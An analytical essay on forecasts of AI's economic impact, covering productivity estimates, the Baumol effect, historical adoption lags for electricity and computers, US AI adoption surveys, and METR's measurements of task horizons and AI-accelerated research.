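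In *AI meets trade*, another OECD study, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) add international trade and expect AI to raise growth in real income per head by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year, depending on the country. Countries that adopt AI slowly still gain something, because they can import cheaper services from faster adopters. In *GenAI, Growth, and the Multi-Sector Multipliers*, Kuusi (2025) models Finland and also finds large gains passing from suppliers to customers. The model gives less than 0.5 points a year in its baseline scenarios, and more than 1 point if firms automate more.

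### Why uneven progress slows growth: the Baumol effect

The last step in the OECD's model lowers the estimate to account for uneven progress across industries. When one industry becomes much more productive, its prices fall. Unless people buy much more of its products, they spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on things that have hardly improved. The economist William Baumol described this in 1967. As the industry's share of the economy shrinks, further improvements in it add less to overall productivity.

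In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, half work in office services and half in hands-on services such as nursing and building. Each worker produces one unit, and households want equal amounts of the two services, whatever they cost. AI then makes office workers eight times as productive, while the productivity of hands-on workers stays the same. Workers move from office to hands-on services to keep the output of the two equal.

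| Output per office worker | Office workers (also their % share of spending) | Output of each service | Gain from the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | – |
| 2 | 33 | 67 | 33% |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 8 | 11 | 89 | 11% |

If households had kept splitting their spending equally between the two services, each doubling would have added 41% to total output. Instead, the gains shrink with each doubling, and total output can never exceed twice its original level, however good AI becomes at office work.

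Keeping workers in the industry that is improving makes matters worse. If nobody could move in this example, hands-on output would stay at 50, households would want only 50 units of office services to go with it, and AI would add nothing. Filippucci, Gal and Schief prove a more general version of this result in their appendix. One of their main scenarios therefore combines inflexible demand with workers who cannot change industries, to show a more severe Baumol effect.

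Filippucci and colleagues report that total factor productivity in US computer and electronics manufacturing rose by about 800% between 1995 and 2007, while the industry's share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%.

The Baumol effect is minor for AI gains as small as the OECD expects, as long as workers can move. If office work in the example became 10% more productive instead of twice as productive, total output would rise by 4.8%, compared with 4.9% if spending shares stayed constant. Filippucci and colleagues likewise find a small effect when workers and capital can move freely, or when households readily switch to whatever becomes cheaper. The effect is therefore a weak objection to a forecast of half a point a year, but a much stronger one to forecasts in which AI makes some kinds of work many times more productive.

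### An estimate from Claude conversations

All the task-based estimates so far rest on a few experiments. In November 2025, Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory of Anthropic published an estimate based on how people use the company's chatbot, Claude.

Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took the user with it. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken 1.4 hours without AI, and put the time saving at about 80%. At one extreme, it estimated that curriculum-planning work took users 11 minutes instead of four and a half hours. For checking diagnostic images, the estimated saving was only 20%.

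Tamkin and McCrory matched the conversations to the US catalogue of occupational tasks. They weighted each task by its share of working time, which Claude also estimated, and by the occupation's share of total wages. Tasks that never appeared in the sample counted as zero. If the whole economy takes ten years to adopt AI, the result is an additional 1.8 points of labour productivity growth a year, or about 1.1 points of TFP.

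The result depends heavily on the 80% time saving. A task that takes a fifth of the time is five times as productive, and Tamkin and McCrory enter this as a logarithm, ln 5 ≈ 1.6. Their formula gives a total of 18% over ten years if such tasks make up about 11% of wages, a smaller share of work than Acemoglu counts as exposed. With a saving of 40%, as in the 2023 writing experiment, the same 11% would yield about 0.6 percentage points a year.

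There are good reasons to think 80% is too high. Claude's estimate is based only on the conversation, so it leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting the work afterwards. People also tend to use Claude for jobs it does well, but the calculation applies the saving to every instance of a task across the economy. Earlier randomised trials mostly found smaller savings, and in one case AI slowed people down.

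Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software jobs with recorded durations. The estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the real durations, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, even though Claude was given only a title and a short description of each job. Claude overestimated short jobs and underestimated long ones, and its estimates were too high overall. The test covers only one occupation, and no comparable test checks Claude's estimates of how long people took with its help.

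Claude also fails at some of the tasks people give it. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, January 2026) found that its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Allowing for failures reduces the 1.8 points to about 1.0, according to *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, a summary of the research by Gend, a vendor. *AI Economics* (2026) gives Anthropic's range as 0.7 to 1.8 points.

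However, the estimate assumes that AI stays at its late-2025 level. Tamkin and McCrory expected rapid improvement and suggested that their figure might be roughly a lower bound, but it could be one only if the savings they started from were real.

### Do newer models save more?

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tried to measure that improvement. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional assignments that took 26 minutes on average. Some worked alone, and the rest had one of 13 language models of different ages. Experienced people in the same field judged the work, and participants earned $15 if it was acceptable and $30 if it was good. Those with AI earned 81% more basic pay per minute, and their average grade was 3.9 out of 7, compared with 3.3 for those without it. Each year of progress in the models cut the time taken by about 8%.

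Merali projected this trend five years ahead, to the middle of the decade, which turns the 81% gain into 175%. The next step was to put that number into Acemoglu's formula:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 0.199, or about 20% over ten years

This substitution is invalid as it stands because Acemoglu's formula requires a cost saving, and Merali entered a gain in output. The other two inputs multiply to 11.3%, the share of GDP spent on labour in exposed tasks. Even a free and instant AI could not save more than that. A worker who produces 175% more per hour needs 64% less time for each task, so the correct input is 64%.

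Merali also dropped the 23% figure for the share of work where AI is profitable, arguing that running a model costs almost nothing compared with a professional's pay. That criticism is fair, but removing the term amounts to assuming that every firm uses AI for all exposed work. The table shows how much the two choices change the cumulative gains over ten years.

| How the gain enters the formula | AI used on all exposed work | On half | On 23% |
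|---|---|---|---|
| Additional output, 175% (Merali) | 19.9% | 9.9% | 4.6% |
| Logarithm, 101% (Anthropic's method) | 11.5% | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| Time saved, 64% (Acemoglu's method) | 7.2% | 3.6% | 1.7% |

The top row assumes that when a consultant can write nearly three reports in the time one used to take, clients will buy them all at the old price. In the middle row, clients spend the same total on reports as before, and in the bottom row they buy the same number. Most office work probably falls between the lower two rows. If firms use AI on half of the exposed work, those rows give about 0.4 to 0.6 points a year, close to the OECD's estimates.

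Part of the 8% trend is the difference between having AI and having none, because Merali treated people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022. The projection adds the trend to an 81% gain that already includes this difference, so it counts the difference twice. On the other hand, using the middle of the decade understates the gain after ten years, which depends on the models of the tenth year. By then, the trend would have raised the projected gain from 175% to more than 300%.

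On assignments that took several steps in other software, such as building a spreadsheet chart and emailing it, AI made no statistically significant difference to pay per minute. But participants had only a chatbot with limited access to tools, while today's agents do this kind of work themselves.

On analytical assignments, the best models scored above 6 out of 7 on their own, but people using AI averaged about 4.3, whether their model was weak or strong. An employer would have got better reports by giving the whole job to one of the best models instead of to a person using it.

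## The case that adoption takes decades, and how fast firms are adopting

Potential savings from AI on a task add nothing to output until somebody uses AI for that task. The best-known case for slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's large economic effects will take decades to arrive, however quickly the models improve.

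The word "normal" in "AI as Normal Technology" misleads many readers, because Narayanan and Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet. They think machines could eventually do most of today's cognitive tasks, much as engines came to do most physical work. They give no probabilities, but their view amounts to transformative change spread over several decades, with little of it visible by 2030.

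### Four stages at four speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. First, researchers improve methods, such as language models. Companies then turn the methods into products, such as programs that write code. Early adopters try the products, and finally whole organisations, and the laws around them, adapt. In his slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives each stage its own measure: benchmarks for methods, trials with working professionals for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic statistics for adaptation.

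Adaptation is the slowest stage. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that it takes decades and had not really begun even in software, where people adopted AI early. He speculated that companies might one day write their own programs instead of buying them, which would change the whole industry.

Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of statistics to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most still rely on simple methods that are decades old. More complex models are harder to check before use. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One input was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics,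 which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

Some skills also require practice in the real world. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could put them into harder traffic only after they had proved safe in easier traffic. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly gradual progress in other industries, since much of what an organisation knows is unwritten and firms hesitate to share private data. The AI Futures Project, which expects much faster change, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It attributes the slow progress to the number of examples today's systems need, which could fall. That is a fair point about the cause, but the reply gives no evidence that AI systems have already overcome this limit.

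### Why test scores predict economic effects poorly

GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. The exam mostly tests legal knowledge, which language models retrieve well, while lawyers spend much of their time on work with no single right answer, such as preparing a filing. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks generally have this problem, because the tasks that suit them are easy to score and tend to be the least like professional work.

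Employers most need to know whether an AI agent's failures are predictable, and an average score doesn't show this either. Suppose an agent processes 70% of invoices correctly. A company can hand over the kinds of invoice it always gets right, but if the errors are unpredictable, someone has to check every invoice. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and measured their consistency, their robustness to small changes, their ability to recognise their own errors and the damage they did when they failed. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

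This is the best evidence for a barrier in the technology itself, and it explains why a firm might sensibly wait. It also makes the theory less distinctive, because developers can work on reliability in the laboratory, and a much more dependable model would shorten the delay without any change in how firms are run.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have changed since 2025

In September 2025, the two wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that people who had warmed to their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them had misunderstood that view. They said their timelines never depended on progress stalling, so a breakthrough should not count against them either. They did concede that a new AI capability now reaches hundreds of millions of people at once, whereas households had to wait years for affordable computers and fast connections. They think this has probably made adoption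 slightly faster and made it feel dramatically faster.

Two months later, Narayanan and Kapoor signed a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three people who wrote *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI companies automate their own research and soon build machines far more capable than people. Both sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well and more cheaply. They also agreed that early 2029 would probably look much like 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if strong AGI is in wide use within a decade.

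Some of the statement's predictions now look wrong. Its signatories expected that AI would not work on its own for long periods before strong AGI, and that even in early 2029 it would not independently discover new science. By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) and three colleagues were describing, in *AI as Normal Technology*, mounting evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. AI systems have also proved famous conjectures, which comes close to discovering new science if mathematics counts as science.

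These failures concern what AI can do, but the economic argument depends on how fast organisations change. Narayanan made a stronger version of that argument in July 2026, saying that today's models could already transform the economy and that the remaining barriers would take a couple of decades to clear even if the models stopped improving. He made an exception for AI that improves itself, which could make the future unlike the past, though he doubts it would put people out of work quickly.

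The blogger oliviahelens objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that AI's gradual effect so far does not show that it is continuous with past technologies. The joint statement supports this objection. In it, people who disagree completely about 2035 made nearly the same predictions for 2029, so slow adoption in the next two years would do little to show which of them is right.

### Electric motors and computers

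Narayanan and Kapoor rest much of their case on the economic historian Paul David, who described the electrification of American factories in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). When Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, a typical factory had one large steam engine. The engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. Machines that needed the most power had to stand near the engine, and the whole shaft had to turn even when only one machine was running.

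The first factory owners to buy electricity usually replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shaft and belts. This saved little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own small motor, because they could then arrange machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-storey factories around a production line. Workers gained autonomy, and firms changed how they hired and trained them. Few owners would scrap a working steam-powered plant, so much of the change had to wait until old factories wore out.

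According to Jan Beger's newsletter post *The Installation Trap*, electric motors supplied 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Growth in manufacturing total factor productivity hardly changed between 1899 and 1919, then averaged 5.3% a year over the next decade. More than half of factory power was electric before productivity growth sped up, so a high adoption rate need not mean that gains are close.

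David wrote about electricity to explain a puzzle about computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, which economists now call Solow's paradox. Intel had sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, and US productivity growth had stayed low since. David suggested that offices were at the same stage with computers as factories had been with electricity when one big motor drove an overhead shaft. His analogy held up well. Productivity growth sped up from the mid-1990s, about 25 years after the microprocessor, and slowed again about a decade later.

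The delay was nearly 40 years for electricity and about 25 for the microprocessor. If AI takes half as long as the microprocessor did, counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the boom will start in 2035. A boom by 2030 requires a delay of less than eight years.

Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule. The comparison is also flawed because factories had to be physically rebuilt, whereas AI runs on computers and networks that firms already own. Firms still need to redesign work, as they did in the earlier cases, but nobody has a good way to estimate how long that will take.

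### The productivity J-curve

Firms pay employees to redesign work, but national statistics miss much of what this produces. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains the consequences. When a company buys a machine, statisticians count it as investment and include it in GDP. When its employees spend months rewriting procedures and retraining one another, the company is also investing, but the statistics record only the cost. Measured productivity therefore falls while firms reorganise and later rises faster than actual productivity, forming a J shape on a graph.

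Take a company with 100 employees who each produce one unit a year. For two years, five of them stop producing and reorganise the work around AI. In the third year they go back to their old jobs, and everyone produces 4% more than before.

| Year | Units produced | Reorganisation, valued at its cost | Measured productivity growth | Growth with reorganisation counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | – | – |
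| 1 | 95 | 5 | −5% | 0% |
| 2 | 95 | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 104 | 0 | 9.5% | 4% |

Even the 4% overstates the technology's contribution. The company has put ten units of work into reorganising, and if investments normally earn 10% a year, one of the four additional units is an ordinary return on that work. The other three are a gain in TFP, but statisticians who cannot see the investment will attribute all four to TFP.

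Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would be about 16% above the official level if it included the unmeasured investment that accompanied computer hardware and software.

The J-curve can be used to excuse any technology that has yet to show results, so it is useful to estimate how much growth it could hide. In the second year of the example, the company is still reorganising, but measured growth is back to zero because hidden investment lowers measured growth only while it is increasing. In a $30 trillion economy, hidden investment would have to rise by about $150 billion every year to lower measured growth by half a percentage point a year, reaching $600 billion a year after four years. Lowering measured growth by 1.5 points would take $1.8 trillion a year by then, about 6% of GDP. The J-curve could plausibly conceal modest gains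 from AI, but it is a poor explanation for the absence of a boom. A reorganisation that will fail also produces the same early dip as one that will succeed.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI since September 2023. Every two weeks it surveys 200,000 businesses, drawn in rotation from a panel of 1.2 million (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). At first it asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% to about 10% by late 2025 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, such as marketing or accounts, and the figure jumped to about 18%. The jump came from the change of question, so the two series should not be joined.

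*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a study of the Census Bureau's AI supplement, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. These firms employed 32% of workers, because large firms are more likely to adopt AI. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50–60% used it. Of all the firms using AI, 57% used it in no more than three business functions, most often sales.

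Adoption has sped up during 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17–20% of firms used AI between December and early May. The share was 24.6% in the survey of 21 September to 4 October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the same data by the consultancy Kent Applied. In Willison's averages over six surveys, updated to 22 October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49.

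Firms have predicted their own AI use fairly well. At the start of 2025, around 9% said they would be using AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that actual use was in line with that by the end of June. Firms' answers in the winter supplement implied that 22% would be using AI within six months. Actual use was no higher than 20% in early May but had passed 22% by the autumn.

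The share has risen by 7.3 percentage points since November 2025, a period of less than eleven months. At that pace, about half of US firms will be using AI at the start of 2030. If that counts as widespread adoption, the ten-year period in Goldman Sachs's forecast would start around then. The OECD's slow scenario, in which 23% of firms use AI after ten years, is not necessarily out of date, because the OECD economists mean use in a firm's core business. The older Census question, which gives a figure of 10%, is the closer match for that.

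A single chart of the survey data can be misleading. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo used Census data to show AI use falling among large companies, and many readers took it as the start of a decline. Willison's updated chart shows use rising steadily among firms of every size since February 2026.

### How much of the work involves AI

A firm counts as a user in these figures if one employee asked a chatbot for help with one advertisement, so surveys of workers give a better idea of how much people use AI. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey Americans aged 18 to 64 every quarter. Their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) shows that the share who use generative AI for their job rose from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*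 adds that 39.2% had used it in the previous week, and that workers used it during 6.3% of all working hours.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the polling company Gallup, reports that in August 2026, 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. The table orders the measures from the loosest definition of a user to the share of hours.

| Measure for the United States | Latest figure | Date |
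|---|---|---|
| Employees using AI at work a few times a year or more (Gallup) | 53% | August 2026 |
| Workers using generative AI for their job (Bick and colleagues) | 45% | April–June 2026 |
| Workers who used it in the previous week (The FRED Blog) | 39% | April–June 2026 |
| Employees using AI a few times a week or more (Gallup) | 32% | August 2026 |
| Firms using AI in any function in the previous two weeks (Kent Applied) | 25% | September–October 2026 |
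| Employees using AI daily (Gallup) | 16% | August 2026 |
| Working hours in which workers use generative AI (The FRED Blog) | 6% | April–June 2026 |

AI can therefore look widespread or rare, depending on how its use is measured. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms use AI, far above the Census figure, and that more than two-thirds of executives use it regularly themselves. But those executives use it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The gap between the two surveys probably arises partly because the Census Bureau counts a family restaurant and a national bank as one firm each.

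The share of work hours spent using AI rose by about half between 2024 and 2026, from 4.1% to 6.3%, mainly because of new users. The number of weekly users rose by 39%, while the share of their work hours spent using AI rose from roughly 14.5% to 16%, or about six and a half hours in a 40-hour week. This suggests that people who have had AI for a while are not yet using it for much more of their work, although a growing number of inexperienced users could be holding down the average.

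If the share of work hours in which people use AI keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach about 11% by mid-2030. If it keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will reach about 17%. Both figures are far below the 40% of work that current models could in principle help with. However, this measure misses a growing amount of AI use because it doesn't count work that agents do on their own.

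AI use is also spread thinly across jobs. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, St. Louis Fed, 2026) reports that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But the share of people using AI for a given task reaches half in fewer than 3% of tasks. The paper also finds that ratings of what AI could do explain only part of the variation in who uses it, and that people doing very similar work differ a great deal in their use of it.

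That last finding supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because two people with the same task could use the same model, so the difference in their use must come from habits, employers or rules. It can also support the opposite forecast. If one accountant already does half a job with AI, another could do the same next year without any new invention.

Few workers report the kind of redesign that made electrified factories more productive. Gallup found in May 2026 that 14% of employees at organisations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. In August, 26% of all employees said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for using AI.

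### Have chatbots spread faster than earlier technologies?

Measured by number of users, generative AI has spread faster than personal computers did. About 40% of American adults had used it within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Generative AI reached 45% of workers in under four years. The earlier technologies on which Arnon based his forecast took about a decade to reach that share.

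Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer cost thousands of dollars and its owner used it for hours, while a chatbot is free to try. They cite an early study by Bick, Blandin and Deming, which estimated that AI assisted only 0.5–3.5% of working hours in August 2024. The current series gives 4.1% for that quarter, which is above that range but of the same order of magnitude. They also dismiss a popular chart that shows ChatGPT gaining 100 million users in two months, faster than Netflix or Facebook, because curious people often try a product that everyone is talking about. ChatGPT apparently took roughly another year to add the next 100 million.

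The evidence suggests that the number of people using AI is growing quickly, but how much they use it is growing more slowly. Rapid uptake still matters for how much people use AI, because it means more people are experimenting. A factory owner could experiment with electrification only once every few decades, whereas tens of millions of workers now try AI on their own tasks every week.

### Adoption from below

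The AI Futures Project argues that its opponents focus on cautious users, who matter little because the most aggressive users determine the pace of adoption. Hospitals buy software slowly, after meetings and training sessions, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The project's reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

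Adoption figures depend heavily on what a survey asks. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, often to transcribe notes, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The Census data partly support both sides. In autumn 2026, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, slightly more than the average for all industries, so this safety-critical sector is not lagging in overall use. But the figure does not distinguish between using AI for diagnosis and using it for administrative tasks such as appointment reminders.

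Radiology shows that a careful profession can adopt AI and still grow. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because machines would outperform them within five years. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and according to Prospect it has 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

Productivity statistics depend more on the average user of AI than on the most ambitious ones. A few industries can adopt AI quickly without raising GDP much if, like software, they are a small part of the economy. The AI Futures Project gives most weight to the possibility that AI will speed up AI research. It expects AI companies to use AI this way, since they face little regulation and know their own products well. If they succeed, slow adoption elsewhere would not hold back the technology itself.

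### Can AI do the integration work?

AI could shorten the delay in its own adoption, because connecting a model to a company's records, rewriting old software and documenting procedures are themselves cognitive tasks. Electric motors, by contrast, could not help redesign the factories that adopted them. The AI Futures Project adds that a language model needs less integration in the first place, because people can brief it in ordinary language, as a lawyer briefs a paralegal.

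Agents that can program for long periods make this argument stronger than it was in 2025, but how far it holds depends on how much of the job is programming. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, testing the result, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. If AI did the coding third instantly and the rest took as long as before, an engineer would complete 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5 times as many projects. Even that large gain would shorten a twenty-year reorganisation to about thirteen years at best.

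Agents may also take over some of the testing and installation, which would shorten the delay further. No adoption survey records whether people or agents did this work, so there is no survey data yet to confirm such a shift. As of 2025, OpenAI was sending its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere use its models, which suggests that the work still needed people then.

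### Can new firms overtake slow ones?

A company founded in 2026 has no old procedures to rewrite, so it can organise itself around AI from the first day, like a factory designed for electric motors, and take customers from competitors that change slowly. Yotzov and colleagues find that younger firms use AI more. Census figures show that small firms use AI least, which could suggest the opposite because most new firms are small. But many small firms are old and have no wish to grow, so the figures may not reflect how much new firms use AI.

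Young firms use AI more, but to raise national productivity substantially they must also be much more productive than the firms they replace, and grow quickly. Suppose firms built around AI produced twice as much per worker as the companies they replaced, and took on another 1% of the national workforce each year. After four years they would employ 4% of workers, and output would be about 4% higher, or one percentage point a year. At that pace, new firms alone could provide a substantial boost by 2030. The adoption surveys measure whether young firms use AI, but not how fast they are drawing workers away from other firms.

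## The case for a transformed economy by 2030

Forecasts of 18% or 30% growth a year depend on four steps. First, AI systems keep improving at their recent pace. Second, they take over the research that improves them. Third, AI companies put as many copies of these systems to work as their computers allow. Fourth, the added output pays for more computers and research, and the cycle repeats.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

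METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long skilled people take to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes about half the time, measured by how long they take people.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, according to tdo (2025, *tdko's Shortform*). By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*) updated METR's results using a set with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The best models, including GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human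 Work*).

Progress has also sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Faisal gives the latest figure as 3.6 months, or about 110 days. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with about a one-in-five chance of more than 40. It reached roughly 40 hours a month before the year ended.

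If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass 25 years of full-time work by the start of 2030. If it doubles every 210 days, as it did earlier, it will reach about ten months. Either horizon would cover most projects that employers give to a single office worker.

These measurements have become very imprecise, though. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and often estimated how long they take people instead of measuring it. Employers also need more than an even chance of success. At a success rate of 80%, GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its horizon at 50%. If that ratio still holds, a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50% would complete tasks of about seven hours 80% of the time.

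In the November tests, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, which is part of its own researchers' job. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is hard to learn in Acemoglu's sense, because developers train models by rewarding right answers and nobody may know for months which direction was right.

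### How much AI is speeding up AI research

A METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

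METR tentatively credits AI with 80% of the speed-up. On that estimate, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI, and AI multiplies that by 1.6. AI would have the same effect if it did nearly 40% of the research work instantly and the rest took as long as before. By the same arithmetic, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to do 90% of the work instantly, including the judgement it lacked in METR's tests.

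The estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders cannot check this judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

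Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when progress is twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

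Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. One year of faster progress at one company is weak evidence that the acceleration will compound.

### Who expects this, and when

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, has AI taking over programming at the leading company in early 2027 and surpassing people at nearly everything around the end of that year. Within months, its projected pace of progress looked too fast. A commenter on tdo's post noted that the scenario implied AI would complete tasks that take people four hours, with 80% success, by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had managed only 25-minute tasks at that rate. In January 2026, the Guardian reported that the authors had moved their forecast for autonomous programming to the early 2030s and for superintelligence to 2034.

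The newest evidence points back toward earlier dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that AI research is speeding up several months ahead of the original scenario, and reports that METR's findings led many people to bring their dates forward. Forecasts that move by several years with each new set of results should get little weight as predictions of a particular year.

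Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. This forecast is about jobs, and it could come true without an economic boom. If unemployment rose from 4% to 15% while GDP stayed the same, output per remaining worker would rise by 13% even though the country would be no richer.

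Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, and Yafah Edelman, its head of data, expect explosive growth somewhat later. In a podcast recorded in 2025, they suggested that if AI companies' revenue doubles every year, economic growth could rise from its usual 2% to 4% by about 2030. They thought growth could reach 10% by 2035, and that their forecasting method would break down by 2040.

The argument from revenue assumes that AI revenue doubles every year, from $30 billion in 2025 to $960 billion in 2030. The increase in the last year alone would be $480 billion, about 1.5% of US GDP. Some of that money would come from abroad, and some would replace spending on other products. Economic growth of 4% therefore requires customers to gain more from AI than they pay for it. That is likely, but the size of the gain is hard to predict from revenue.

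Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extrapolates trends in the inputs to AI development. If these trends continue, the largest models of 2030 will be trained with 1,000 times the computing power of the largest models available when Epoch wrote the report, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch warns that this method cannot predict when AI will match skilled people at every cognitive task, because it cannot forecast abilities that have yet to show any improvement. Epoch's example was proving a substantial new theorem without help, which AI systems have since done, so extrapolation was too cautious on this point.

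### When research speeds up and when it settles

Faster research does not necessarily keep getting faster, because the easiest discoveries come first. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same computers do twice as much work. Economists describe its growth with an idea production function:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

R is the amount of research and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much additional research helps and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

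With human researchers, R grows slowly, and the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of R. If λ/β is 1 and the number of researchers rises by 4% a year, software efficiency eventually rises by 4% a year too. If the number of researchers stops growing, growth in software efficiency slows towards zero.

Once AI does the research, twice as efficient software can run twice as many researchers on the same computers. R then rises in step with A, which gives:

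growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If λ is smaller, research slows down even though AI does all of it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives λ/β > 1 as the condition for runaway growth. It calls the result a "software-only singularity", Tom Davidson's term, because the stock of computers stays fixed.

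The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

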